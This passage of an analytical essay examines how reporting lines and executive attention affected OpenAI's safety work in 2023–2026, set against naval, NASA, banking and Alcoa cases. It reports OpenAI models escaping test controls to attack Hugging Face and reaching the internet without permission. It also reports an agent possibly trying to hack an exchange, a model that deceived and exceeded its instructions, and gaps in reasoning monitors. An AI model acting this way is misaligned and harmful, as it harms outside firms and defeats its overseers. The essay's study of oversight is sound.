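In November 2023 Sutskever, the team's most senior advocate, took part in the board's brief removal of Altman and then lost his board seat. He therefore lost much of his influence four months after the pledge. The attention-based view predicts that the team's resources would suffer. But Altman may also have had less reason to trust Sutskever, and the reported refusals could reflect that.

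The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. If its total compute doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 total would be 2.5 per cent of the total three years later. TIME reported that in August 2024 Altman said the company was committed to giving safety "at least 20% of the computing resources". This second promise covered safety work across the whole company, so it could include tests and filters for current products. OpenAI could have kept it while doing very little of the work described in the first.

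### Competition in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman called the new competitor "invigorating" and said OpenAI would move up some of its releases. That April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving testers days instead of months to examine new models. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient, automated tests.

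Both accounts predict roughly this. DeepSeek's launch dominated the news and alarmed investors. Neither report links a particular rival's launch to a particular test that OpenAI shortened, and a company can also release a model sooner by finishing the product work faster.

OpenAI also delayed a release that would have competed directly with DeepSeek, which let anyone download its model. OpenAI planned to release its own open-weight model in July 2025, but Altman postponed it for more safety tests, its second delay, according to Somatirtha in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a mistake would have been unusually serious. The delay shows that competition did not always outweigh safety, at least when leaders could not correct an error later.

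### Altman's change of duties

When Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security in March 2026, safety lost its regular share of the chief executive's attention. According to SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026), a satirical post, safety went to Mark Chen and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president. The post seems to get Chen's title wrong, since he is chief research officer, but a memo he sent in July shows that he had authority over the safety teams by then.

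The attention-based view predicts that safety's share of people and compute would then decline. OpenAI has published no figures showing whether it did. Altman also told staff in the same message that the company had completed the initial development of its next major model, and The Information described this as a period of heightened competition with Anthropic and Google. Because attention and commercial pressure changed at the same time, even a clear fall in safety's share would not have shown which caused it.

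Weeks earlier, OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team to promote its mission of making AI benefit everyone, so the closure is weak evidence about technical safety work, although some reporters treat the team as Superalignment's successor.

### The merger of safety and research

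In July 2026 Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

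Chen wanted safety work "integrated with frontier-model development, with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that first sees a model just before its launch can only approve it or cause an expensive delay. If its members help plan the model's training, they may be able to prevent faults. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

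The attention-based view predicts that Chen and his critics could both be right. If Glaese reports to Chen, two executives now stand between the head of safety systems and Altman, who oversaw the safety teams directly until March. Either executive can solve a problem before it reaches Altman, or shorten a warning until it no longer sounds urgent. Other industries have much longer experience with separate safety units, but at OpenAI an emergency soon after the merger left little time to observe the merger's effects.

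In August, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded another team, Preparedness, at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) added the denial to an article based on the newspaper's report and admitted that the article's publisher should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

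Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different dangers. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. An OpenAI employee still used the title "preparedness lead" in September, which suggests that at least part of the work continued under that name.

Whether someone compares the risks matters more than the name. A model might fall just short of alarming in two subjects, yet be dangerous because it combines them. Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now saw all the risks together. Under the arrangement OpenAI described, Jain could do this, but she would also have to run the rest of the safety organisation.

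### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models got past the company's controls during tests and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed some of the misbehaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know its significance. Testing resumed, and the company did not discover the intrusion until about two weeks later.

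The attention-based view explains this better than incentives do. Passing on the observation would have taken almost no effort, and no executive could have wanted the company's models to attack another firm. As at NASA, people in one part of the organisation knew something that decision-makers needed to know. The merger cannot have caused the missed warning, because the team first saw the problem before July. Altman had given up oversight by then, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the news would have reached him under the old arrangement.

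OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not given its internal tests all the protections it applies to customer products. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The gap in protection supports the prediction that leaders protect current products first.

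The gap was narrower than that suggests. Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, although no customer had asked for either. It had focused on the work it considered riskiest. There was also a technical reason to remove some protections from a test of what a model could do, though removing them would not have prevented anyone from monitoring the test.

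#### What OpenAI stopped

After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored this work piece by piece. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that safety and alignment work would be the first to move into the new, more secure systems.

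Some of the restrictions arose separately, from concern about Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a set of risk thresholds first published in December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), staff had reached this conclusion the night before, and the company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

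A rule written more than two years earlier led OpenAI to pause within about a day of a test result, before any customer had used the model. This fits Ocasio's expectation that rules direct attention. But the framework left the judgement to OpenAI's leaders, who made it 18 days after learning that other models had attacked a real company. They might have judged the same scores more leniently in June.

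#### Where the compute went

In an interview quoted by thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring. The best public figure is for the monitoring, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20 per cent of the compute used to run the models it monitors. Heath (2026) pointed out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that this is not 20 per cent of everything the company runs internally. If monitored work made up 30 per cent of OpenAI's compute, for example, monitoring it would add about 6 per cent to the total. The figure can't show whether OpenAI kept its promises of 2023 and 2024.

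In the week after 7 August, the processors assigned to the restricted Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall. By implication, Astra's share of the processors in the analysis dropped from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by about 2 per cent.

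The restriction took Astra off most of its processors, but OpenAI did not say how much of the freed compute went to safety. Other models used most of it, and experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, when the company said its safeguards had caused great cost and delay. Both may be true, since many small experiments can continue while one very large run waits. An executive who orders a pause still has to decide how to use the idle processors, or project teams will quickly find uses for them.

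The events of these months are also evidence against a strict version of the prediction about reporting lines. Safety probably received more compute in August than in March, even though its leaders had stopped reporting directly to Altman in between. A crisis had brought his attention back to safety anyway. The reporting line may still matter in quieter months, when nobody outside the company is asking about safety.

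### The second pause and the withheld model

In a later post, OpenAI said it restarted the large training run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. Six days after the restart, it launched GPT-6 Astra and said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

On 20 September another OpenAI model reached the internet without permission during a test. OpenAI published a report five days later and paused training of its most advanced models again. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the August improvements had not been enough. An OpenAI employee said the company had stopped all use of its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems further.

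The second incident does not show that attention had faded. The August safeguards were still in force, and the company stopped a wider range of work in response to what seems to have been a much smaller breach. It also reacted faster. In the summer, about eight weeks passed between the first warning and a full investigation, while in September the company investigated, published and paused within five days. New rules may have helped. OpenAI had clarified when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, and staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But everyone at the company was also watching for another escape, which alone could explain the speed.

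The September account may have been incomplete. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend.

Days later, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

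This is the clearest evidence against the more pessimistic half of the prediction about mergers. Two months after safety moved under research, very unwelcome news about a major product reached people who could cancel it, and they did. The cancellation also weighs against the idea that competition always shortens testing, because OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

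Still, the news came from formal tests in a month when executives were already focused on safety. An engineer's unproven suspicion in an ordinary month, like those that led to no action in May, would be a harder test of their attention. The public also can't know how many objections never reached executives.

OpenAI lost less by withholding GPT-6.1 than it may appear. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it gave up an improvement but kept its flagship product. It soon released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* it promised businesses better work at lower cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the new models, has a section on deception and is dated 17 November. Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October it would have released GPT-6.1.

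By December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack, too little time to see whether the surge of attention would fade. Microsoft's development rules lasted for years after the excitement of 2002, while other parts of its security work declined unnoticed. OpenAI has made some of its response routine. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors everything Astra models do, and an alignment test can block a model even from internal use. If these rules survive both a year without another public incident and a major launch by a rival, the prediction about structure will have passed a real test.

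### Other pressures on OpenAI

OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing before it merged safety with research. A planned listing could push a company either to pause training or to continue it. Heath thought a public company that announced such a pause could expect a strong market reaction, which is a reason to keep training. But investors would also dislike another attack on an outside company, and a pause would do less harm than that. Because the listing could explain either choice, it does little to help us decide between the two accounts.

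OpenAI's filing for a listing is a reason to read its posts with care. On the day of the filing, the company published a statement about building AI to benefit everyone, and TechRadar thought the timing made it look more like public relations. Financial considerations may also have influenced the changes to the Preparedness team. Constantin's original article said the company had described these changes as streamlining before the listing.

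Legal pressure had also increased by July. Attorneys general from 42 states were investigating OpenAI and had demanded information about its advertising, use of personal data and internal policies. The investigation is a weak explanation for the training pauses because none of those subjects is the containment of models under test. It may have made executives more cautious about safety in general, and more careful to record that they had acted.

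The attack itself brought more direct pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that in July executives at other AI companies demanded that OpenAI explain what had happened, and that OpenAI promised a technical report after a review overseen by its board's safety committee. Publishing the late-May warning a month later was embarrassing, but refusing would probably have damaged trust more. In September Altman made an argument for focusing on safety that was commercial as well as moral. He accepted that it would have a downside, but said it was worth it to keep confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

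OpenAI also risked losing its researchers. Heidecke and several other senior people who had worked on safety had recently left. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more would have followed without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If he is right, the company had a strong incentive to slow down that was unrelated to customers or the law. Freedman also expected market pressure to help determine how long the effort would last.

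Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to doubt that one company's restraint is enough. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected OpenAI to hold back on its own when necessary, but wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce common safety standards. Pachocki clearly pays attention to the risk, yet his remedy is close to the one the incentive account recommends. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for withholding GPT-6.1 but objected that a private company should not make that decision.

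Anthropic is the closest comparison. It was also preparing to list its shares, it sold similar products, and its models had also entered outside systems during tests. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced a pause on its most capable models, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. By early September, it had revealed a temporary pause in some of its advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two companies had different leaders but made similar choices after similar incidents, which suggests that outside pressures and the incidents themselves mattered more than either company's reporting lines. But they disagreed in August under much the same commercial pressure, so differences in how their leaders understood the danger may also have mattered.

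## Giving safety its own authority and reporting line

OpenAI's 2026 merger placed its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research. Navies, space agencies and banks have more often taken certain decisions away from the managers responsible for schedule and cost. Engineers call the power to make these decisions *technical authority*. A manager with a launch date can still argue for the launch, but needs signed approval from someone who hasn't committed to a date.

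### Rickover's direct lines

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until January 1982. He placed his own representatives in shipyards and contractors' factories and had them report directly to him rather than to local managers. Captains of nuclear ships also wrote to him about their reactors. At headquarters he read carbon copies of his staff's draft letters, called "pinks" after the colour of the paper, so he saw what engineers had written before their superiors could shorten it. In Ocasio's terms, these were extra channels to the top, and they worked only because Rickover spent much of his day reading.

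The day after Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an executive order to preserve the naval nuclear propulsion programme's "basic structure, policies, and practices" (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*). Under the order (Reagan Library, 1982), one director leads the programme in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, needs the president's approval, and serves eight years unless the secretaries of both departments agree to change the term. An official who wants a ship early will therefore often leave office before the director does. The director formally reports to the energy secretary through another official but also has direct access to the secretary (U.S. Code, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*). Congress provided in 1984 that the order would stay in force until another law changed it,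 so a president cannot withdraw it alone. A law of December 2025 restates that protection (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

The director, however, is responsible for more than safety. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* describes a programme with "cradle-to-grave responsibility", whose staff design, build and maintain the reactors. The engineers who judge whether a reactor is safe belong to the same organisation as those who design it, but are separate from the admirals who want the ship at sea.

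The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that by 2003 the programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. With a record that long, the true rate is unlikely to be above about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. The record can't show how much the reporting lines contributed, because the programme also had generous funding, no competitors, and officers whom Rickover had interviewed himself. Independence also meant that few people were in a position to correct Rickover while he was in charge. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines under his supervision.

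### The Thresher and SUBSAFE

Rickover's authority covered the reactor but not the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive with 112 officers and sailors and 17 civilians aboard (Eccles, 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*). The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The shipyard had recently tested 145 of the submarine's brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14 per cent of them below standard, but it did not test the rest. If the same share of all 3,000 or so joints was below standard, the Thresher sailed with about 400 substandard joints.

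The Navy responded within the year with SUBSAFE, a certification programme with a deliberately narrow purpose. It covers only whether the hull will keep the sea out and whether the crew can recover from flooding. Certification goes through these steps:

1. Engineers identify every part whose failure could flood the submarine or prevent it from surfacing, and approve the design of those parts.
2. Suppliers and the shipyard document what each part is made of, and workers sign for each weld and joint.
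3. The yard tests the finished systems.
4. Auditors check the records against the submarine before its sea trials, and the Navy certifies it only if they are complete.
5. Anyone who later opens a certified system must record the work and have the system certified again. Inspections and audits continue for as long as the submarine is in service.

At every step, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning a measurement or observation that another person can check. An experienced welder's word is not enough. If a record is missing, the part counts as uncertified, even if everyone believes it is sound. On the eve of the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that their rocket was not ready.

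Authority over a submarine is divided among three parties. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements, and a separate safety and quality office checks compliance. The manager can choose the cheapest solution that the technical authority accepts, but can't add to the accepted solutions. Sullivan (2003), who was then responsible for the technical requirements, described this arrangement to Congress after the Columbia accident in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

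Sullivan counted 16 submarines that the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Many were primitive, so the years after the Second World War make a fairer comparison. The Navy lost three submarines between 1946 and April 1963. At that rate, it would have lost about nine more in the next 50 years. It lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Orzalli, a former chairman of the programme's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine was lost in those 50 years. The count leaves out the Miami, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set it on fire in 2012.

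Better designs and longer experience must explain some of the improvement. But the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 2000, so modern submarines did not become safe in every navy.

SUBSAFE itself has needed correction. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of whether the programme's discipline had slipped, and the following year it set up the separate safety and quality office. In 2016 Rear Admiral Moises DelToro was still warning staff against "ignorance, arrogance and complacency", the Naval Sea Systems Command reported. The programme also depends on honest records. In 2021 a metallurgist at a leading supplier of steel castings for submarines pleaded guilty to fraud. The paperwork had looked complete to auditors, but the Justice Department said she had falsified results for more than 240 batches of steel over about three decades.

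### NASA builds its authority twice

The Columbia investigators studied both naval programmes and recommended a similar arrangement for the shuttle. NASA already had a safety organisation, but it relied on the shuttle programme for much of its money and could do little analysis of its own. The investigators complained of its "silence" over the foam. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins," according to a report by Warwick for Flightglobal.

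The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's recommendation, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, gave an independent authority specific powers. It would set technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also run the system for reporting hazards, verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and "decide what is and is not an anomalous event". Headquarters would fund it directly. Under these rules, the managers who labelled the foam loss of October 2002 an "action" could not have made that decision themselves.

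NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to individuals through warrants, a practice borrowed from the Navy. Each warrant holder could approve or refuse decisions about one system or engineering discipline. The holders were independent, but there were few of them, and most of the engineers they needed worked for someone else. Project staff could also be unsure whether the warrant holder or their own chief engineer made the final decision.

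Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, wanted the directors of its field centres to answer for technical quality, because the centres employed most of the engineers. Over the next two years NASA replaced the warrants with a structure it has largely kept. A project's chief engineer now works beside the project manager but belongs to the centre's engineering organisation. Safety and medical staff have parallel reporting lines. If the chief engineer and the project manager disagree, each can take the dispute up their own line, as far as the administrator.

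The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no-go" because foam might still come off small ramps on the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely, though one safe landing is poor evidence that Griffin was right. But unlike on the night before the Challenger launch, the objection reached the person with final authority in plain terms, and he had to take responsibility for rejecting it.

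#### What the safety panel has found

Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967. It can recommend changes to NASA but can't order them. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) called reprisals against staff who raise safety concerns "exceedingly unlikely". The panel was more worried about norms that subtly discourage people from speaking up, such as dismissive replies.

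A year later the panel was less comfortable. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), it listed four conditions for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. It doubted that NASA could keep up its oversight with a shrinking staff. The workforce was heading for about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. Technical authority depends on staffing because an engineer with the right to refuse a waiver still needs colleagues who can check the calculation behind it.

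The panel also criticised NASA over Boeing's Starliner capsule, which lost five thrusters and briefly lost control near the space station on its first crewed flight, in 2024. NASA did not at first declare a mishap or even a serious close call, which left staff at both organisations confused about who was responsible for the risk. The Columbia investigators had wanted an independent authority to settle such questions. The contract added to the confusion because NASA was buying a service, and its staff hesitated to assert their own responsibility for a spacecraft that belonged to Boeing. NASA did not class the flight as a mishap of the most serious type until February 2026.

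In May 2026, *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* (Isaacman, 2026) announced that Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, would also become chief engineer, and that the directorates that run missions would report to the administrator instead of to him. Isaacman argued that this brought NASA closer to the Columbia investigators' conclusions, since the chief engineer would no longer direct the missions he advises on. This does make the chief engineer more independent, but Kshatriya also supervises the directors of NASA's centres, so he must divide his time between the agency's senior engineering job and another large one. Isaacman also asked him to strengthen the technical authorities "with a bias toward achieving the Agency's goals with rigorous impatience", which is in some tension with keeping them free from schedule pressure. In October 2026, NASA (2026) announced that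 the astronaut and engineer Christina Koch would be acting deputy chief engineer, which may reduce Kshatriya's workload.

The panel's record shows how much an adviser can achieve without a veto. Its 2025 report concluded that Artemis III, then planned as a Moon landing, could not be flown "with appropriate margins of safety". Two days after the report, NASA announced major changes to the programme, and Artemis III became a practice flight in Earth orbit. Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence, because NASA had been discussing changes for some time. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the panel praised many of his reforms but said it would ask NASA to re-examine Artemis IV, which is now to make the landing. NASA was requiring the landing craft to land once without a crew and restart its engine,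 but not to fly back to lunar orbit. Isaacman, who wants astronauts on the Moon before January 2029, can decline the panel's advice.

### Chief risk officers

Banks divide the work in a similar way. Lenders and traders earn revenue by taking risks, and a chief risk officer sets limits on those risks, measures them and reports breaches. A trading desk must ask the officer for permission to exceed its limit. The officer's power depends on who hears about a refusal and whether the head of trading can easily get it reversed.

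The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 let researchers compare many banks under the same shock. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, examined American banks' share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no significant relationship with performance, or a negative one. The comparison depends heavily on the minority of banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and those boards may have been more cautious in other ways too.

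Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the chief risk officer's standing in more detail. For just over 70 large American bank holding companies, they built an index from facts such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower risk in the next.

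Following the same banks over time makes this better evidence than a one-time comparison. But a bank's leaders choose how much to pay a risk officer, and leaders who want less risk will probably choose both a strong officer and safer loans. The index also mixes attention with incentives, because leaders listen to a well-paid officer and the officer has more reason to stay and argue.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to use more of the new, riskier kinds of derivatives. One of their explanations is that other managers became less watchful once someone else was officially responsible for risk. Another is that many of the new officers saw their job as raising returns for a given level of risk rather than reducing risk. These results don't necessarily conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's,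 since a bank can create the post without giving its holder real standing.

At the British bank HBOS, the risk function had weak standing. Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk, lost his job in 2004. In 2009, after the bank had needed a rescue, he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned its leaders they were growing too fast, and that a sales manager with no background in risk management had replaced him. HBOS rejected his account, citing an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG that found no merit in his claims. Keeping Moore might not have saved the bank, because much of what he had challenged involved sales to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from lending to companies.

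In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which had evidence beyond Moore's account, found that the central risk staff had low status compared with the lending divisions. It also found that successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field and knew their next promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. An officer who hopes to run a lending division in two years has a strong reason not to offend it, regardless of the formal reporting line.

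### Separate or embedded

Someone who works with a team every day learns of problems early but may come to share its concern about deadlines. An outside reviewer is freer to object but may hear of problems too late, or hear only what the team chooses to pass on. In an invented example, an embedded tester notices 90 per cent of serious faults and objects strongly enough to stop a launch over half of those, while an outside reviewer notices half and stops a launch over 90 per cent of those. Each therefore stops a launch over 45 per cent of all serious faults. Someone with the tester's knowledge and the reviewer's freedom would do so over 81 per cent, which is why the longest-lived designs combine the two roles.

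NASA's present arrangement tries to create that person by seating an engineer with the project and having someone else decide the engineer's pay and promotion. The Navy's reactor engineers are fully involved in design, but their whole organisation is separate from the people who need the ship. In SUBSAFE, shipyard workers produce the evidence and outsiders judge it. At the company with the office agent, a safety engineer could attend the product team's daily meetings but report to the chief executive, with the power to refuse a launch after any unexplained loss of data. The head of product could appeal, but to overrule the refusal, the chief executive would have to accept the risk in writing.

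Completely separating safety from the work it oversees has a weaker record than fully integrating the two. A separate safety unit depends on the people it checks for money and information, and NASA's safety staff were short of both before the Columbia accident. A separate unit can also give everyone else an excuse to stop looking for risks, as Pernell and colleagues suspect happened at banks. Full integration has also gone badly. During Columbia's last flight, Linda Ham was assessing the foam strike while also preparing the next launch.

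These cases are a biased sample, because the Columbia investigators chose the naval programmes as models for their success, and nobody has counted the organisations that set up similar authorities and still had disasters. The cases also don't separate the effects of attention and incentives, since a technical authority changes both what information reaches executives and what the person in the post stands to gain. SUBSAFE's precise rules probably explain much of its success. An auditor can point to a missing weld record, but a risk officer who dislikes a fast-growing loan book has only a judgement to set against this year's profits. AI developers are mostly in the risk officer's position, because they have few tests whose failure everyone accepts as a reason to stop.

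The Navy could also keep a submarine in port without losing business to a competitor. A firm that gives its safety officer a veto bears the cost of every delay alone, unless its competitors have to do the same. The Federal Reserve set a common rule for large American banks in 2014, requiring each to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Silicon Valley Bank still went about eight months without one in 2022. As interest rates rose, it changed the assumptions in its risk model so that its exposure looked smaller, and it collapsed in March 2023.

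## Changing what reaches leaders every day

A chief executive who won't let anyone else stop a launch can still change which problems reach senior leaders, how soon they do and who gets rewarded for dealing with them. These changes are usually easier to make than giving someone else a veto. But the same people still make the decisions, so the changes help only if those people decide differently once they know more.

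### Alcoa's 24-hour rule

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa, an American aluminium company, in 1987. Alcoa had already hired a head of safety, issued a policy signed by its top 12 officers and trained everyone in the company. Bill O'Rourke, who later ran safety there, recalled in Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012) that none of this had improved safety much.

O'Neill wanted to know within 24 hours about anyone, anywhere in the world, who was too badly hurt to return to work. The report had to explain who was hurt, why, and what the plant had done about it. O'Rourke remembered plant managers phoning in these reports, while O'Neill said 26 business unit vice-presidents phoned him personally, according to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001). When O'Neill found that executives at his monthly meeting hadn't heard about the previous day's injury, he had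 the reports sent to them too.

The rule affected people far below the executives. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *His top priority would have to be something that everybody could agree* (2021), the journalist Charles Duhigg explains that a unit president with a day to explain an injury and present a plan needed to hear about it from the vice-presidents at once. The vice-presidents in turn needed floor managers who collected workers' warnings and suggestions before anything went wrong. In Ocasio's terms, one new channel at the top forced each unit to build others beneath it.

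O'Neill made safety the first item at every quarterly business review. He also gave safety audits the same standing as financial ones, so a manager who failed either had to explain it to the board. Supervisors were supposed to fix a hazard the same day instead of budgeting for it next year, so small repairs didn't have to go through the budget stages where safety requests tend to get cut.

Alcoa's lost-workday rate, the number of injuries a year per 100 full-time workers that keep someone off work, fell 92 per cent, from 1.86 in 1987 to 0.14 in February 2001. It kept falling after O'Neill left. His successor, Alain Belda, continued the routine O'Neill had started, and described the rate in Alcoa (2003) as "part of the dashboard that we watch every day".

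Duhigg also reports that Alcoa promoted only people who embraced the system. The company therefore changed its managers' incentives as well as their attention, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

#### How much of the improvement was real?

Other American manufacturers also reported fewer injuries that kept people off work. *The changing composition of lost-workday injuries* (Ruser, 1999) shows their rate falling from 4.2 in 1987 to 2.4 in 1997, and Alcoa's sustainability report for 2004 puts it at 2.0 in 2000. If Alcoa had only matched that decline, its rate would have been about 0.9 in 2000, but it was below 0.2.

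Conway and Svenson (1998), in *Occupational injury and illness rates, 1992–96*, attribute much of the national decline to reforms of workers' compensation and to growing awareness of hazards. Those causes affected Alcoa's competitors too, so they can't easily explain why Alcoa improved so much more.

A lost-workday rate can also fall because injured people return sooner to lighter duties. In the primary metal industries, which include aluminium, the rate of injuries that led to days off work fell from 5.2 to 3.7 between 1986 and 1997. But the rate of injuries that led only to restricted work rose from 0.9 to 3.5, so the combined rate rose.

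Alcoa's figures suggest that it also gave injured workers lighter duties. In 2000 its lost-workday rate was less than a tenth of the manufacturing average, but its rate for all recordable injuries was about a third of the average (2.89 against 9.0). EHS Today's *Alcoa Reports 'Safest, Most Environmentally Efficient Year on Record'* lists a lost-workday rate of 0.09 for 2013, or 0.35 when workers on restricted or different jobs are included. A recordable rate a third of the average is still very good. That rate includes restricted work and improved every year from 1987 to 2004, so lighter duties can't account for all of the progress.

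Some managers broke the rule. At an annual meeting in the 1990s, a Benedictine nun told O'Neill that Alcoa was hurting people in Mexico. He replied that he would have known within 24 hours if that were true. His investigators found that carbon monoxide had overcome about 170 people at a plant and that the head of the business had suppressed the news. O'Neill publicly dismissed him, although he ran Alcoa's most profitable business. Years later, after an anonymous call to Alcoa's compliance line, an investigator found 52 unreported incidents at an Australian plant whose manager had told staff not to report them.

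In both cases, the truth came from someone other than the manager responsible for reporting it. Nobody knows how many incidents stayed hidden. Underreporting was common enough nationally that the House Committee on Education and Labor devoted a staff report to it, *Hidden Tragedy* (2008).

Deaths are much harder to hide than injuries. Alcoa recorded nine in 2000, six of them among contractors, and three in 2004, the year its lost-workday rate first fell below 0.1. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they show that a company can have a very low injury rate and still have fatal hazards. O'Neill's rule measured personal safety. An injury triggered the call, so he would not have been called about a near explosion that hurt nobody. BP had taken false comfort from similar figures before the Texas City refinery explosion.

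### How nuclear operators compare one another

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every American utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined, according to David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell.

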